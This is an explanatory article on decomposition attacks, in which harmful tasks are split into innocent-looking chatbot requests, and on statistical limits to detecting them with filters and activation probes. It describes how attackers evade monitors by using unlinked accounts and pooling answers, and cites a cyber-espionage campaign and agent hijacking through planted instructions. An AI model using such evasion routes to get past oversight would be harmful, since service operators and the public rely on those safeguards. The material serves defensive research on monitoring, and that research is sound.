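# Limits on detecting harmful intent spread across innocuous requests

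## What does it mean for harmful intent to be hidden in harmless requests?

Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, try to prevent harmful use by training the models to refuse dangerous requests and by running separate filters on inputs and outputs. Most of these safeguards judge one request at a time, which works well enough when a request is openly harmful but much less well when someone splits a harmful task into several ordinary questions and combines the answers. Researchers call this a decomposition attack. Some of them are trying to build better safeguards against it, while others take a more mathematical approach and study how well any safeguard could work.

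### A museum theft in three questions

Suppose a thief who wants to rob a small museum asks a chatbot when the museum closes on Thursdays, what kind of glass museums use in display cases, and where the delivery entrance is. Visitors ask about closing hours every day, conservators, who look after the objects, ask about glass, and caterers need to find the delivery entrance. None of the answers is secret or is itself a plan for a theft, but the thief combines all three into a plan at home.

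A thief and a visitor can ask about closing hours in exactly the same words. An employee of the chatbot company who reads the thief's question therefore has nothing to be suspicious of, and more experience or time would not help.

### Wording, use and purpose

A *monitor* is any rule by which a person or program decides, from what they observe, whether to allow, block or flag a request. Writers on AI safety often describe monitors as judging "intent", but that can mean the wording of the request, how someone could use the answer, or the purpose of the person who asked.

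Intent is easiest to judge when it appears in a request's wording. Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave, Claude should answer a user who asks how to whittle a knife, but not one who adds that the knife is for killing a sister. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of contrast with 115 sets of prompts, each of which keeps the task fixed while the stated purpose varies from benign through ambiguous to malicious. Its four human annotators accepted the "malicious" label on every malicious prompt they checked. So people can identify intent quite reliably when a request states it, but the thief's requests leave it out.

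Developers have been moving towards judging how an answer could be used instead of how the question is worded. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe why OpenAI did so. Its older model o3 received two prompts that sought exactly the same information. It answered the neutrally worded one in full and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. The test in OpenAI's revised policy is whether a response would make a harmful act materially easier, whatever the tone of the question. However, the researchers still sorted their test prompts by "intent" based on wording alone. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, extend the idea from one answer to many. They argue that stated intent is a property of the prompt, which anyone can reword. They propose keeping an inventory of what a user has obtained across sessions and raising a flag when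 it covers enough of a known harmful project.

That inventory still does not establish the person's purpose. A registrar at another museum who is arranging to lend a painting needs to know when the building closes, what glass the case has, and where the van should unload, and so ends up with all the information the thief has. Their requests have the same wording and the answers enable the same things, although only the thief intends to steal.

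The limits are on detecting the purpose behind a request. A service can read the request's wording and estimate, with some error, what an answer would enable. But under certain conditions, it cannot tell from the requests which of the people asking intends harm.

This leaves the service free to refuse. Anthropic's document suggests imagining that 1,000 different users have all sent the same message, and choosing the response that is best across all of them. It adds that some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline them even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to do harm. A question about closing hours clearly should be answered under this test. Whether the service answers or refuses, its decision applies to every sender. Anthropic suggests that this way of thinking can also help when a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. It probably does when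 a piece is a little risky on its own, but when a piece is as innocent as a question about closing hours, the service will answer everyone, including the thief.

### The terms

A *fragment* is one request in a set whose combined answers serve a harmful task that no single answer completes. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) uses nearly the same criterion to build a benchmark: no subtask may be a harmful instruction in isolation, and completing all of them must achieve the harmful task. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds two requirements, because without them an attacker would have no reason to split the task. The service must refuse the whole task when asked directly, and the attacker's own weaker model must be unable to do it without the service's help.

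A *matched benign request* is an ordinary user's request for the same information or function that a fragment asks for. The two match if their answers provide the same thing, so a caterer who writes "where do I park the van to unload?" has sent a match for the thief's third question. Sun and colleagues worked with programming tasks, so they could define a match exactly. They counted a benign request as a match only if the code returned for it passed the same tests as the code returned for the fragment.

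The *detection rate* is the share of malicious cases that a monitor flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of benign cases that it flags. Suppose 1,000 people ask about the delivery entrance and two of them are planning a theft. A monitor that flags one of those two and 50 of the other 998 people has a detection rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of about 5%, but 50 of the 51 people it flags are innocent.

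A monitor's false-alarm rate depends heavily on which benign requests are counted. Most people who use a chatbot ask about things like recipes or homework. If one benign request in a thousand concerns a delivery entrance, a monitor that blocks every such question has a false-alarm rate of only 0.1% over all benign requests, even though it blocks every caterer who asks. Sun and colleagues therefore measure false alarms separately for matched benign requests, like the caterers', and unrelated ones. In their main tests, a monitor may block at most 1% of the matched requests and at most 0.5% of the unrelated ones.

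Detection results can mislead in a similar way. The thief needs all three answers, so blocking any one of them spoils the plan. A monitor that blocks 10% of these questions at random will stop about 27% of thieves who try each question once (1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27), even though it cannot tell a thief from a visitor. Sun and colleagues point out that a fall in successful attacks may only mean that the monitor is blocking everybody more often. Testing whether it can tell the two apart requires comparing how often it blocks fragments with how often it blocks their matches.

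*Linkage* is the service's ability to tell that several requests come from the same person or group. The service can mistake a thief with three accounts for three people, or a family sharing one account for one person. *Pooling* is combining answers outside the service, where the service cannot observe it. The thief does this, but the visitor, the conservator and the caterer, who have never met, do not.

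### How this differs from a jailbreak

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content it would normally refuse to produce. That content appears in the output, where a filter could detect it. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses this fact to distinguish jailbreaks from decomposition. Some jailbreaks can look like decomposition because they cut a forbidden phrase into pieces inside the prompt or approach the forbidden subject gradually over a long conversation, but they all still need the model to state the forbidden content at the end. Someone who splits a task doesn't need this, because they aim to learn a forbidden answer from permitted ones. The paper calls such a person an inferential adversary. Even a model that no jailbreak could fool would, and should, still tell the thief when the museum closes.

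Filters catch split tasks less often than jailbreaks. Glukhov and colleagues tested both attacks, using the same attacking model, on questions about hazardous biology and chemistry. On the biology questions, a standard safety filter raised 0.34 flags per attack when the attacker split the question and 1.15 when it used a jailbreak; on the chemistry questions, the filter raised 0.30 and 2.07. An attack typically took six exchanges, so the filter didn't flag most of the fragments.

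In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured the same gap differently. They asked how often a filter gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, where guessing would give 0.5. The filter reached 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on fragments. After they trained it on examples of the attacks it would face, it reached 0.89 and 0.76. Because 0.76 is well above guessing, the fragments, which a small model had written automatically, still carried some trace of where they came from. The harmless prompts were pieces of test questions that leading models answer without objection, not messages from ordinary users. The experiment therefore shows that split tasks are harder to detect than jailbreaks, but not that they are impossible to detect.

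Real cases tend to combine harmless-looking requests with other tactics. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers who used Claude against roughly thirty organisations. They broke the operation into small tasks that looked innocent on their own. They also told the model that it worked for a legitimate security firm and was doing defensive testing. Anthropic reasonably calls this a jailbreak, since the attackers put a false story into the text, where a monitor can at least examine it. Brown and colleagues cite a case closer to the museum example, in which people applied for remote jobs under false identities and had language models draft their cover letters and interview answers. Honest applicants often ask for the same help.

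### The claim and its two conditions

The central claim is that if each request is benign in itself and legitimate users send it too, no monitor that judges only the requests can catch most malicious users without also blocking a large share of the legitimate users who want the same thing. This is because the more alike the two groups' requests are, the closer any monitor's detection rate must be to its false-alarm rate. More computing power or a better reading of the text does not change this.

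Both conditions are needed. Suppose one fragment is not benign, because the thief needs instructions for silencing the museum's alarm. A monitor can refuse that request and hardly any visitor will notice. Since the plan needs every fragment, that refusal stops it. Whether a harmful task can be done without any such fragment depends on the task, and no theorem settles it in general. Sun and colleagues started from 491 synthetic programming tasks that commercial models refused outright. Splitting the tasks into fragments produced a complete working result for 262 of them. The rest dropped out because the fragments, or their assembly, failed when the researchers ran the code.

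Suppose instead that every fragment is harmless, but one of them is a request that legitimate users do not send. For example, the thief might ask how many minutes the delivery door stays unlocked after the last van has left. The fact is harmless in itself, but caterers have little reason to ask for it. The rarity of the question is therefore evidence of harmful intent, and a monitor can act on it with little effect on other users.

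This condition also comes in degrees, which makes it the harder one to check. Legitimate users may send a fragment often or seldom, in slightly different words, or at different times of day, and a monitor can use any such difference as evidence. Sun and colleagues generated their matched benign requests with language models, so their experiments show what follows if the overlap exists but, as they acknowledge, not how much of it there is in real traffic.

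### Four settings

How much a monitor can do depends on what it has to go on, and four settings need separate treatment.

In the most limited case, the monitor has access to only one request. It has the text of the question about the delivery entrance, and perhaps a record of the model's internal activity while processing that text, but no information about who asked or what else they asked. Most deployed safeguards work like this.

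A linked sequence shows that the same account asked all three museum questions, which is much better evidence of harmful intent because few visitors care about display-case glass. Isak and Dressman assume this setting when they collect a user's sessions under one user ID, and so do Brown and colleagues, whose defender can follow a stable account. Linking is still not proof, since someone like the registrar could ask all three questions for legitimate reasons. Sun and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that no ordinary user ever collects a complete set of fragments, an assumption that favors the defender.

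If the thief asks each question from a separate, unlinked account, the service's records look the same whether the three accounts belong to one thief or to three strangers. The only difference is that the thief pools the answers, and that happens outside the service. Coordination between accounts isn't enough to identify them, because ordinary people coordinate too. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), a study of attempts to copy a model by collecting its answers, gives the example of hundreds of students turning to the same problems in the same week because of a homework deadline. Isak and Dressman leave accounts of this kind to future work.

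Finally, a service may have evidence beyond the requests. Sun and colleagues list payment records, reputation, privacy-preserving credentials, and trusted reports of what happened afterwards, along with measures that restrict what a user can do with an answer. None of these measures depends on interpreting the request, so the limits on interpreting requests don't apply to them. However, they have drawbacks for privacy and access. For example, if the museum gave the location of its delivery entrance only to people with a booking number, a caterer still preparing a bid would have to telephone.

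## How does overlap with ordinary users limit any classifier?

How well a monitor separates malicious users from benign ones depends on how much the two groups' requests differ and on how well the monitor uses that difference. Long before chatbots existed, statisticians worked out the best possible separation for a given amount of difference, and the proof is short.

### Total variation distance

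We write x for everything the monitor observes about a request. This may be the text alone, or it may include the model's internal activations or the account's earlier requests, and the argument is the same in each case. We then write m(x) for the share of malicious users' requests that look like x, and b(x) for the share of benign users' requests that do.

The *total variation distance* (TV) between the two groups is the largest difference in how likely any one event is in each group. An event can be any set of observations, such as all requests that mention glass. If 30% of malicious requests and 10% of benign requests mention glass, TV is at least 0.20, and it is higher if another event has a bigger gap. TV is 0 when both groups send every request equally often, and 1 when they have no requests in common.

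The gap between the two groups' probabilities is largest on the set of all observations that malicious users send more often than benign users do. Each group's probabilities sum to 1, so the malicious users' excess on this set equals their shortfall on all other observations. TV is therefore half the sum of |m(x) − b(x)| over all x. The lecture notes *Kullback Liebler 1* (2023) give this result as part of Scheffé's theorem.

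Now take any monitor that always makes the same decision about the same observation, and let S be the set of observations it flags. Its detection rate is the probability of S among malicious requests, and its false-alarm rate is the probability of S among benign ones. TV is the largest difference that any set can show, so

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ TV.

A monitor that sometimes decides at random is a mixture of deterministic monitors. Its two rates are averages of theirs, so the inequality holds for it too, which completes the proof. The proof doesn't depend on how the monitor chooses S, the set of observations it flags, so the same ceiling applies to a keyword list, a human reviewer and a superintelligent model.

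Researchers often report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the detection rate and the share of benign cases that the monitor lets through. The inequality caps it at 1/2 + TV/2. If TV is 0.05, no monitor can exceed 52.5%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, states the same limit in terms of errors. The share of malicious cases missed and the share of benign cases flagged must total at least 1 − TV. With a TV of 0.05, a monitor that misses 10% of malicious cases must flag at least 85% of benign ones.

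### The best possible monitor

A service usually decides how many false alarms it can tolerate, then looks for the best detection it can get at that rate. *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Neyman and Pearson, 1933) gives the best rule for this. The rule ranks observations by their *likelihood ratio* m(x)/b(x), the probability of observation x from a malicious user divided by its probability from a benign one. It flags the observations with the highest ratios first and stops when it reaches the allowed false-alarm rate. The Neyman-Pearson lemma states that no other monitor with the same false-alarm rate has a higher detection rate.

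Flagging an observation x adds b(x) to the false-alarm rate and m(x) to the detection rate. With a fixed limit on false alarms, a classifier therefore detects the most by flagging the observations with the highest ratio m(x)/b(x) first.

Tulsiani's notes give a short proof of this. Let f(x) be the probability that the likelihood-ratio monitor flags x, g(x) the probability that a rival monitor does, and c the first monitor's threshold for the ratio m(x)/b(x). Where m(x) is greater than c·b(x), f(x) is 1, so f(x) − g(x) cannot be negative. Where m(x) is smaller than c·b(x), f(x) is 0, so f(x) − g(x) cannot be positive. The product (f(x) − g(x))·(m(x) − c·b(x)) is therefore never negative. Summing it over all x shows that the first monitor's detection rate minus the rival's is at least c times the first monitor's false-alarm rate minus the rival's. If the rival raises no more false alarms than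 the first monitor, it therefore cannot detect more.

Suppose that a service receives three types of request, with these frequencies:

| Request type | Benign users | Malicious users | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.45 | 1.125 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.8 |

The absolute differences are 0.05, 0 and 0.05, so the total variation distance, which is half their sum, is 0.05. A classifier's detection rate can exceed its false alarm rate by at most this distance. If the service tolerates false alarms on 1% of benign requests, the detection rate can be at most 6%.

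The best monitor falls far short of that. Type A has the highest ratio, but flagging all of it would flag 40% of benign requests. To keep false alarms at 1%, the monitor can flag only one type-A request in 40, chosen at random. That gives a false-alarm rate of 0.025 × 0.40 = 1% and a detection rate of 0.025 × 0.45 = 1.125%. Mao (2022) proves the lemma in *Hypothesis Testing* for tests that randomise in this way, so no other rule with the same false-alarm rate does better. Flagging 1% of all requests at random would detect 1% of harmful ones.

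Real services do not usually choose at random which requests to flag, and they receive more than three types. A monitor might flag only the type-A requests with odd wording. If that wording is more common among malicious users, it belongs in x, and the table needs another row. Otherwise, choosing by wording is no better than choosing at random.

The service must also decide how many false alarms are acceptable, because the lemma does not set that number. Neyman and Pearson compared this to deciding how many judges' votes should be needed to convict a prisoner. Whether it is worse to convict an innocent person or acquit a guilty one depends on the punishment and the danger to the public.

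### Low false-alarm rates

The gap between 6% and 1.125% arises because a monitor can reach the TV ceiling only by flagging many people. In the example, it has to flag every type-A request, which gives a detection rate of 45% and a false-alarm rate of 40%. Few companies would run a chatbot that turned away 40% of its ordinary users.

At low false-alarm rates a different inequality matters. Suppose that no observation is more than L times as probable from a malicious user as from a benign one. Then m(x) is at most L·b(x) for every observation the monitor flags, and adding these up gives

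detection rate ≤ L × false-alarm rate.

With L = 1.125, a false-alarm rate of 1% allows 1.125% detection, exactly what the best monitor achieves. The two ceilings compare as follows:

| False-alarm rate | Ceiling from TV | Ceiling from the largest ratio | Best monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 1.125% | 1.125% |
| 10% | 15% | 11.25% | 11.25% |
| 40% | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| 75% | 80% | 84.4% | 80% |

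The ratio inequality is well known in the study of privacy. In *A Statistical Framework for Differential Privacy*, Wasserman and Zhou (2008) analyse ways of publishing data that keep every such ratio below a fixed cap, whichever individual's record the database contains. They prove that when someone tries to infer from the published data which of two people is in the database, their detection rate is at most the cap times their false-alarm rate. They add that measuring closeness by ratios is crucial because it protects rare cases. The same inequality limits how well a classifier can detect the thief.

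Rare cases also give a monitor its best chance of detecting malicious requests. Suppose that 5% of malicious requests are questions about how many minutes the museum's delivery door stays unlocked, that no benign user ever asks this, and that the other 95% have the same mix as benign requests. TV is again 0.05. A monitor that flags only the question about the door detects 5% of malicious requests with no false alarms. If it also flags 1% of all other requests at random, it detects 5.95%. That is more than five times the best monitor's detection rate in the three-type example, at the same TV and false-alarm rate.

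The average similarity between malicious and ordinary users does not determine how well a monitor that must raise few false alarms can do. Its performance depends more on whether malicious users send anything, even rarely, that ordinary users almost never send. If they don't, a monitor held to a strict limit on false alarms, such as the 1% that Sun and colleagues set for matched benign requests, will detect almost nothing.

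### A hundred malicious requests in a million

The calculations so far have used rates within each group and ignored the groups' sizes. Suppose a service with the three request types receives a million requests, of which 100 are malicious. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best monitor flags 9,999 of the 999,900 benign requests and, on average, 1.125 of the malicious ones.

A flag is therefore very weak evidence about the person who gets it. It raises the chance that a given request was malicious from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 8,900.

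The rarity of malicious requests also limits the monitor. With a much better monitor that caught 90 of the 100 malicious requests at the same false-alarm rate, more than 99% of flags would still fall on innocent people. For half the flags to be right, the monitor's detection rate would have to be about 10,000 times its false-alarm rate.

Flags are more reliable when malicious requests are more common. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict a model's misbehaviour before it happens, assumes that roughly 8% of real user queries are malicious. At that rate, a flag from the best monitor in the three-type example would raise the chance that a request is malicious from 8% to 8.9%. But such a count can include only queries that someone recognised as malicious. It would miss well-made fragments, whose true share could be much higher or lower than 1 in 10,000.

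Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured how rarity affects detectors for a related problem. An attacker can hijack an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email, by planting instructions in something the agent reads. One of the paper's detectors ranked a hijacked session above a harmless one 88% of the time, but when 2% of sessions were hijacked, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. There were 49 harmless sessions for each hijacked one, so a hijacked session was only about four times as likely to be flagged as a harmless one.

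Standard tests hide this because they contain so many attacks. In eleven published evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues examined, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets. Changing only the share of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks, moved the proportion of alerts that were correct between 3.9% and 11.7%. A monitor for split tasks has the same problem when many of the benign requests it sees match the fragments.

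### Uncertainty about one person and identical groups

A monitor can do better than chance even when no request proves that its sender is malicious. In the three-type example, benign users send all three types of request, so none of them is proof of malice, but the best monitor still does slightly better than chance.

A monitor can separate malicious requests from benign ones very well and still give weak evidence about any one person. Suppose that type A makes up 99% of malicious requests and 1% of benign ones. A monitor that flags type A has a detection rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. But a type-A request doesn't prove malicious intent, because some benign users send it too. If only 100 requests in a million are malicious, about 99% of the monitor's flags will be wrong.

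Monitors are limited to chance performance only when the two distributions are identical. TV is then 0, and every monitor's detection rate equals its false-alarm rate. A monitor's balanced accuracy is therefore 50% whatever share of users it flags, even if it flags everyone or no one.

TV depends on which people the comparison includes. Thieves and visitors can both type "when does the museum close on Thursdays?", but if thieves ask it more often, TV across all requests from the two groups is above 0. Among people who typed exactly those words, a monitor that reads only the text receives the same input every time, so TV is 0. The monitor may therefore have some success telling thieves from visitors in general traffic, but none among matched requests.

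Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, warns against the same confusion between possibility and frequency in a different setting. Logicians had shown that for some kinds of violation, any single transcript could have come from a system that follows the rule or from one that breaks it. That result does not show that the two systems produce each transcript equally often, and if they don't, a monitor can use the difference to help tell them apart.

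### When a monitor does worse than it could

Xu then tested how much of the available difference language models use. The task was to spot data leaks between customers of a shared service, not to judge users' intentions. A customer asks an assistant for a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and the monitor must determine whether the detail it gives belongs to that customer or to someone else.

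In the experiment, Xu controlled TV exactly. For each of 40 kinds of detail, Xu prepared four interchangeable values, drew two at random, and tossed a coin to decide which belonged to the customer. A leaked value therefore looked the same as a correct one, and TV was 0. To raise TV, Xu replaced a growing share of the leaked values with values of the wrong kind, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. When every leaked value was of the wrong kind, TV was 1 and a perfect monitor was possible. A 20-line program that checked whether the value was on the list for the requested detail scored 100%.

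Nine language models served as monitors, ranging from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. All were well behind the best models of late 2026. At a TV of 0 they scored about 50%, the most that any monitor could. At a TV of 1 they averaged only 60.9%, and the best reached 70%. More capable models did not measurably outperform weaker ones, but nine models are too few to detect anything but a large effect.

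Xu added an instruction to check whether the stated value was of the right kind for the requested detail. Among the seven models tested with and without it, the instruction raised the average at a TV of 1 from 58.9% to 83.8%. At a TV of 0 it made no real difference (50.3% before and 49.2% after), as the theorem requires.

Xu explains such results by dividing a monitor's shortfall from 100% balanced accuracy into three parts. The *irreducible* part, 1/2 − TV/2, is the loss that no monitor can avoid. The *knowledge* part is the loss from lacking facts needed to tell the groups apart, and the *utilisation* part is the loss from failing to use facts the monitor has. In the main experiment, TV was 1, so the irreducible part was zero. The models also had the necessary knowledge, that a blood type is not an address, so Xu assigns their whole shortfall of 39.1 points to utilisation.

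A control experiment isolated the effect of knowledge. The leaked values were again of the right kind, but at a TV of 1 they followed a pattern that only the experimenter knew. It was as if every thief asked about Thursday's closing time and every visitor asked about some other day's, without the monitor knowing. A perfect rule existed, but the models could not work it out from general knowledge, and they averaged 49.8%.

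For a service looking for harmful tasks split across requests, a lack of knowledge probably accounts for much of the error. The likelihood-ratio monitor depends on how often malicious and benign users send each request. A company can count its total traffic, but it seldom learns which of the people asking about museum glass turned out to be thieves, so it may not know how the two groups differ even where they do.

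None of this helps when TV really is 0. When Xu told the models to imagine the service answering the same request again with the other customer's data changed, and then to compare the two answers, they still averaged 50.4%. They averaged 90.0% when Xu actually ran the request again and gave them both answers along with the comparison rule.

The study also shows that people and models can easily miss a difference. In an earlier version, Xu wrote the pairs of values by hand, and two leading language models rated all 40 kinds of detail as impossible to judge from one transcript. A simple count then showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a monitor could have beaten chance by always suspecting that value. Reading a set of fragments and finding that they all look innocent is the same sort of check, so it cannot establish that TV is 0.

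*Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) reports a similar gap between what a monitor caught and what it could have caught. AI agents wrote programs to perform tasks, along with checks meant to raise an alarm if a program stopped working. In one arcade game, the checks written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, missed 69% of failures. When the researchers told Codex that it would be called back to make repairs only if these checks raised an alarm, the checks in its new programs missed 6%. Alarms on programs that still worked barely changed, from 11% to 12%, so the checks had not simply become more likely to raise an alarm. Three open models given the same explanation still missed 84% to 100% of failures.

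A monitor's results can therefore set a lower bound on TV but not an upper one. If the monitor's detection rate exceeds its false alarm rate, TV must be at least as large as the difference, apart from sampling error. If the monitor fails, TV may still be anything from 0 to 1. Privacy auditors reason in the same way. *Empirical Auditing of Edge-Private Graph Generators* (2026) explains that a test that exceeds the promised cap on likelihood ratios proves that the data release leaks more than its designers claimed, but failing to exceed the cap does not prove that the release is private.

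The filter that Brown and colleagues tried on fragments first scored 0.60 at ranking them above harmless prompts, but retraining raised the score to 0.76, so the first score was not a limit. By the TV inequality, a score of 0.76 is possible only if TV between those fragments and those harmless prompts is at least about 0.3, and it could be much higher. To show that TV is low for some other set of fragments, a researcher would need evidence about how often malicious and ordinary users send them, which a filter's failure cannot provide.

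## Can a model's internal activations reveal intent that the text does not?

A simple text filter can miss real differences between malicious and ordinary requests. The model that answers a request analyses it much more thoroughly, so researchers have tried to detect harmful requests from the model's internal activations. This often works when the wording of a request shows that it is harmful, but it cannot work when a malicious user and an ordinary user type the same words.

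### How an activation probe works

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token, called the model's *activations*. An *activation probe* is a small classifier trained on these numbers.

One common kind of probe is simple to build. A researcher runs some harmful and some harmless prompts through the model and records the activations at one layer, condensed into a single list of numbers per prompt. The researcher then subtracts the average list for the harmless prompts from the average list for the harmful ones to get a direction. To score a new prompt, the probe multiplies the prompt's list by this direction, number by number, and adds up the results. It flags the prompt if the total is above a threshold. The model has to process the request anyway to answer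 it, so the probe adds very little computation.

### The data processing inequality

Processing data cannot make two groups easier to tell apart than they were in the original data (the *data processing inequality*). Anyone who has the text and the model can compute the activations and apply the probe, so a monitor that reads activations is a kind of text monitor. The limit on how well any text monitor can perform also applies to it.

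The proof in symbols is also short. As before, m(x) and b(x) are the shares of malicious and benign users' requests that have the text x. Take any monitor that flags a certain set of activations, and let k(x) be the probability that the text x produces activations in that set. If the processing has no random element, k(x) is always 0 or 1. The monitor's detection rate is the sum of m(x)·k(x) over all texts, and its false-alarm rate is the sum of b(x)·k(x), so

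detection rate − false-alarm rate = Σ (m(x) − b(x))·k(x).

Since k(x) lies between 0 and 1, the sum would be largest if k(x) were 1 for every text that malicious users send more often and 0 for every other text. That maximum is the total variation distance (TV) between the two groups' texts, so the TV between their activations is at most the TV between their texts.

At any fixed false-alarm rate, the best monitor of the text detects at least as much harmful intent as the best monitor of the activations. The model computes its activations from the text, so any monitor of the activations is also a monitor of the text.

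However, a model's processing can erase a difference between the two groups' requests. In the earlier example with three types of request, TV was 0.05. If a model produces the same activations for types A and C, those activations occur in 65% of requests from each group, and TV falls to 0.

### From intent to text to activations

A user's intent can affect a model's activations only through the text the user types. If a thief and a museum visitor both type "when does the museum close on Thursdays?", the model computes the same activations for both. If the computation is partly random, for example because the model samples a draft answer, each possible result has the same probability for both.

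A model often receives more than the latest message, such as earlier messages, saved notes about the user or account details. All of this can be evidence of intent, so it belongs in x. By the inequality, the activations then separate the two groups no better than the whole input does.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) applied the inequality to grammar in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. Researchers had been training probes on BERT, an early language model, to find out how much it had learned about features such as parts of speech. Pimentel and colleagues proved that BERT's activations cannot provide more information about a word's part of speech than the sentence itself does. If different sentences never produce exactly the same activations, which they consider a mild assumption, the activations contain exactly as much information as the sentence. A probe's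 success therefore shows that the information is easy to extract from the activations, not that the model has added any.

### Signals computed from a service's records

Sun and colleagues prove a related result for a service that keeps records and decides on requests one after another. Its records can look the same whether one thief sends the three museum questions from unlinked accounts or three strangers send them.

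Sun and colleagues show in Proposition 3 that computing any further signal from its records before each decision does not help the service tell the two cases apart. The signals they list are embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text), classifier scores, summaries, logits (the scores a model gives to each possible next token), activations, draft answers, extra samples and updates to the model's weights. For example, the service could generate a hundred answers to the question about closing hours and study them all, but it would have been just as likely to get the same hundred answers for the visitor.

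The proof considers the requests in order, with the same random draws in both cases. When the first request arrives, the records are the same, so the computed signal is the same, and so is the decision to allow or block. The records are therefore still the same when the second request arrives, and the same argument applies to each later request.

The result holds only if the rule that produces the signal is the same in both cases and does not depend on the hidden facts, which here are who intends harm and who will combine the answers. Retraining a monitor on the requests in the service's own records meets this condition, but retraining it on outside evidence, such as a police report that names one of the accounts or logs of what programs did with the answers, does not.

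These signals therefore cannot improve the trade-off between stopping attacks and blocking ordinary users, since a service that has only the requests could compute the signals itself. This assumes the service uses them only to allow or block requests. If it uses them to remove details from its answers, it may change what the thief learns, but it still cannot tell who the thief is.

### What a model's knowledge adds

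A large model has learned a lot about museums and burglaries, so it might seem able to recognise a thief from a question that looks innocent to everyone else, the way an experienced detective could.

The model's weights are the same whoever sends the request, but the knowledge stored in them can help the model interpret evidence. Suppose thieves ask about Thursdays more often than visitors do, because fewer guards work that evening. Only a model that has learned this can treat the word "Thursdays" as weak evidence of harmful intent. But the evidence is still in the text, and a visitor who types the same question gets the same score as the thief. In Xu's terms, a better model can reduce the knowledge part of a monitor's error but not the irreducible part.

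### Available and usable information

The data processing inequality concerns the information *available* in the text, meaning what an observer with unlimited computing power could extract. Real monitors have limited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines *usable* information as how much seeing the data improves a limited observer's best predictions, and computation can increase this quantity.

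*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives the example of an encrypted message. Decrypting it adds no information, but an ordinary reader can then use more of what it contains. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same point about machine learning. Converting text into features adds no information, but a small classifier may learn more easily from the features than from the raw words.

Activations can help a monitor recognize similar requests that are worded differently. "Where do I unload?", "which door do suppliers use?" and "is there a loading bay?" have few words in common, so a classifier that counts words has to learn about each separately. A language model may give all three similar activations, and a small probe can then treat them alike. Whenever TV is above 0, this can bring a monitor that uses little compute closer to the best possible one.

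David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, show how large the gain can be. They added the same instruction after every user message, asking the model to classify the message as malicious or benign, and applied the probe at the end of that instruction. Because the instruction never varied, it carried no information about the user. They tested the probes on nine collections of malicious prompts, each time with a probe that had not been trained on that collection.

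AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. On Llama 3.1 8B, the instruction raised it from 0.898 to 0.936. The gain was larger at a strict threshold that held false alarms at 1%, where the average detection rate rose from about 31% to 51%.

When the instruction was to choose between "A" and "B", with no meaning attached to either, AUROC rose almost as much, to 0.934, but detection at 1% false alarms fell to about 22%. The detection figures are noisy, and the instruction helped much less on one of the other two models. Still, the available information never changed, so the original probe must have been missing much of it.

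### Probes on openly harmful prompts

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) tested whether a single direction in a model's activations could separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The study covered 12 small models from four families. Each family included a base model, a version trained to follow instructions, and an "abliterated" version modified to remove its tendency to refuse.

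Llorente-Saguer fitted each direction to only 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Some test prompts came from three sources not used in the fitting, including XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

The best method for detecting harmful prompts from a model's activations reached an average AUROC of 0.982 and detected 79.7% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. A simpler method, which uses the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts, reached an AUROC of 0.975 and detected 70.6%. The AUROCs are close, but at that false-positive rate the simpler method misses about 45% more harmful prompts.

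Removing the tendency to refuse changed AUROC by no more than 0.003. A model's activations can therefore mark a prompt as harmful even if the model would answer it. This is useful if an attacker has stopped a service's model from refusing, provided the attacker's wording doesn't also hide the signal. Llorente-Saguer tested only cleanly written, single English prompts and names deliberate evasion as the most likely weakness.

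Because of where the prompts came from, all the harmful ones used for fitting ended in a full stop, and almost none of the harmless ones did. A rule that checked only the final punctuation would have scored above 0.99, so Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation. Other accidental differences may remain, and a probe will use them if they help it separate the examples.

Two safety classifiers that read the text did better than the probes. At a 1% false-alarm rate, Llama Guard 3 detected 93.2% of harmful prompts and WildGuard detected 99.6%. Both are much larger than the models Llorente-Saguer probed, so this isn't a fair comparison of text and activations. A third text classifier, ShieldGemma, detected only 30.4% at that rate, even though its AUROC was 0.939.

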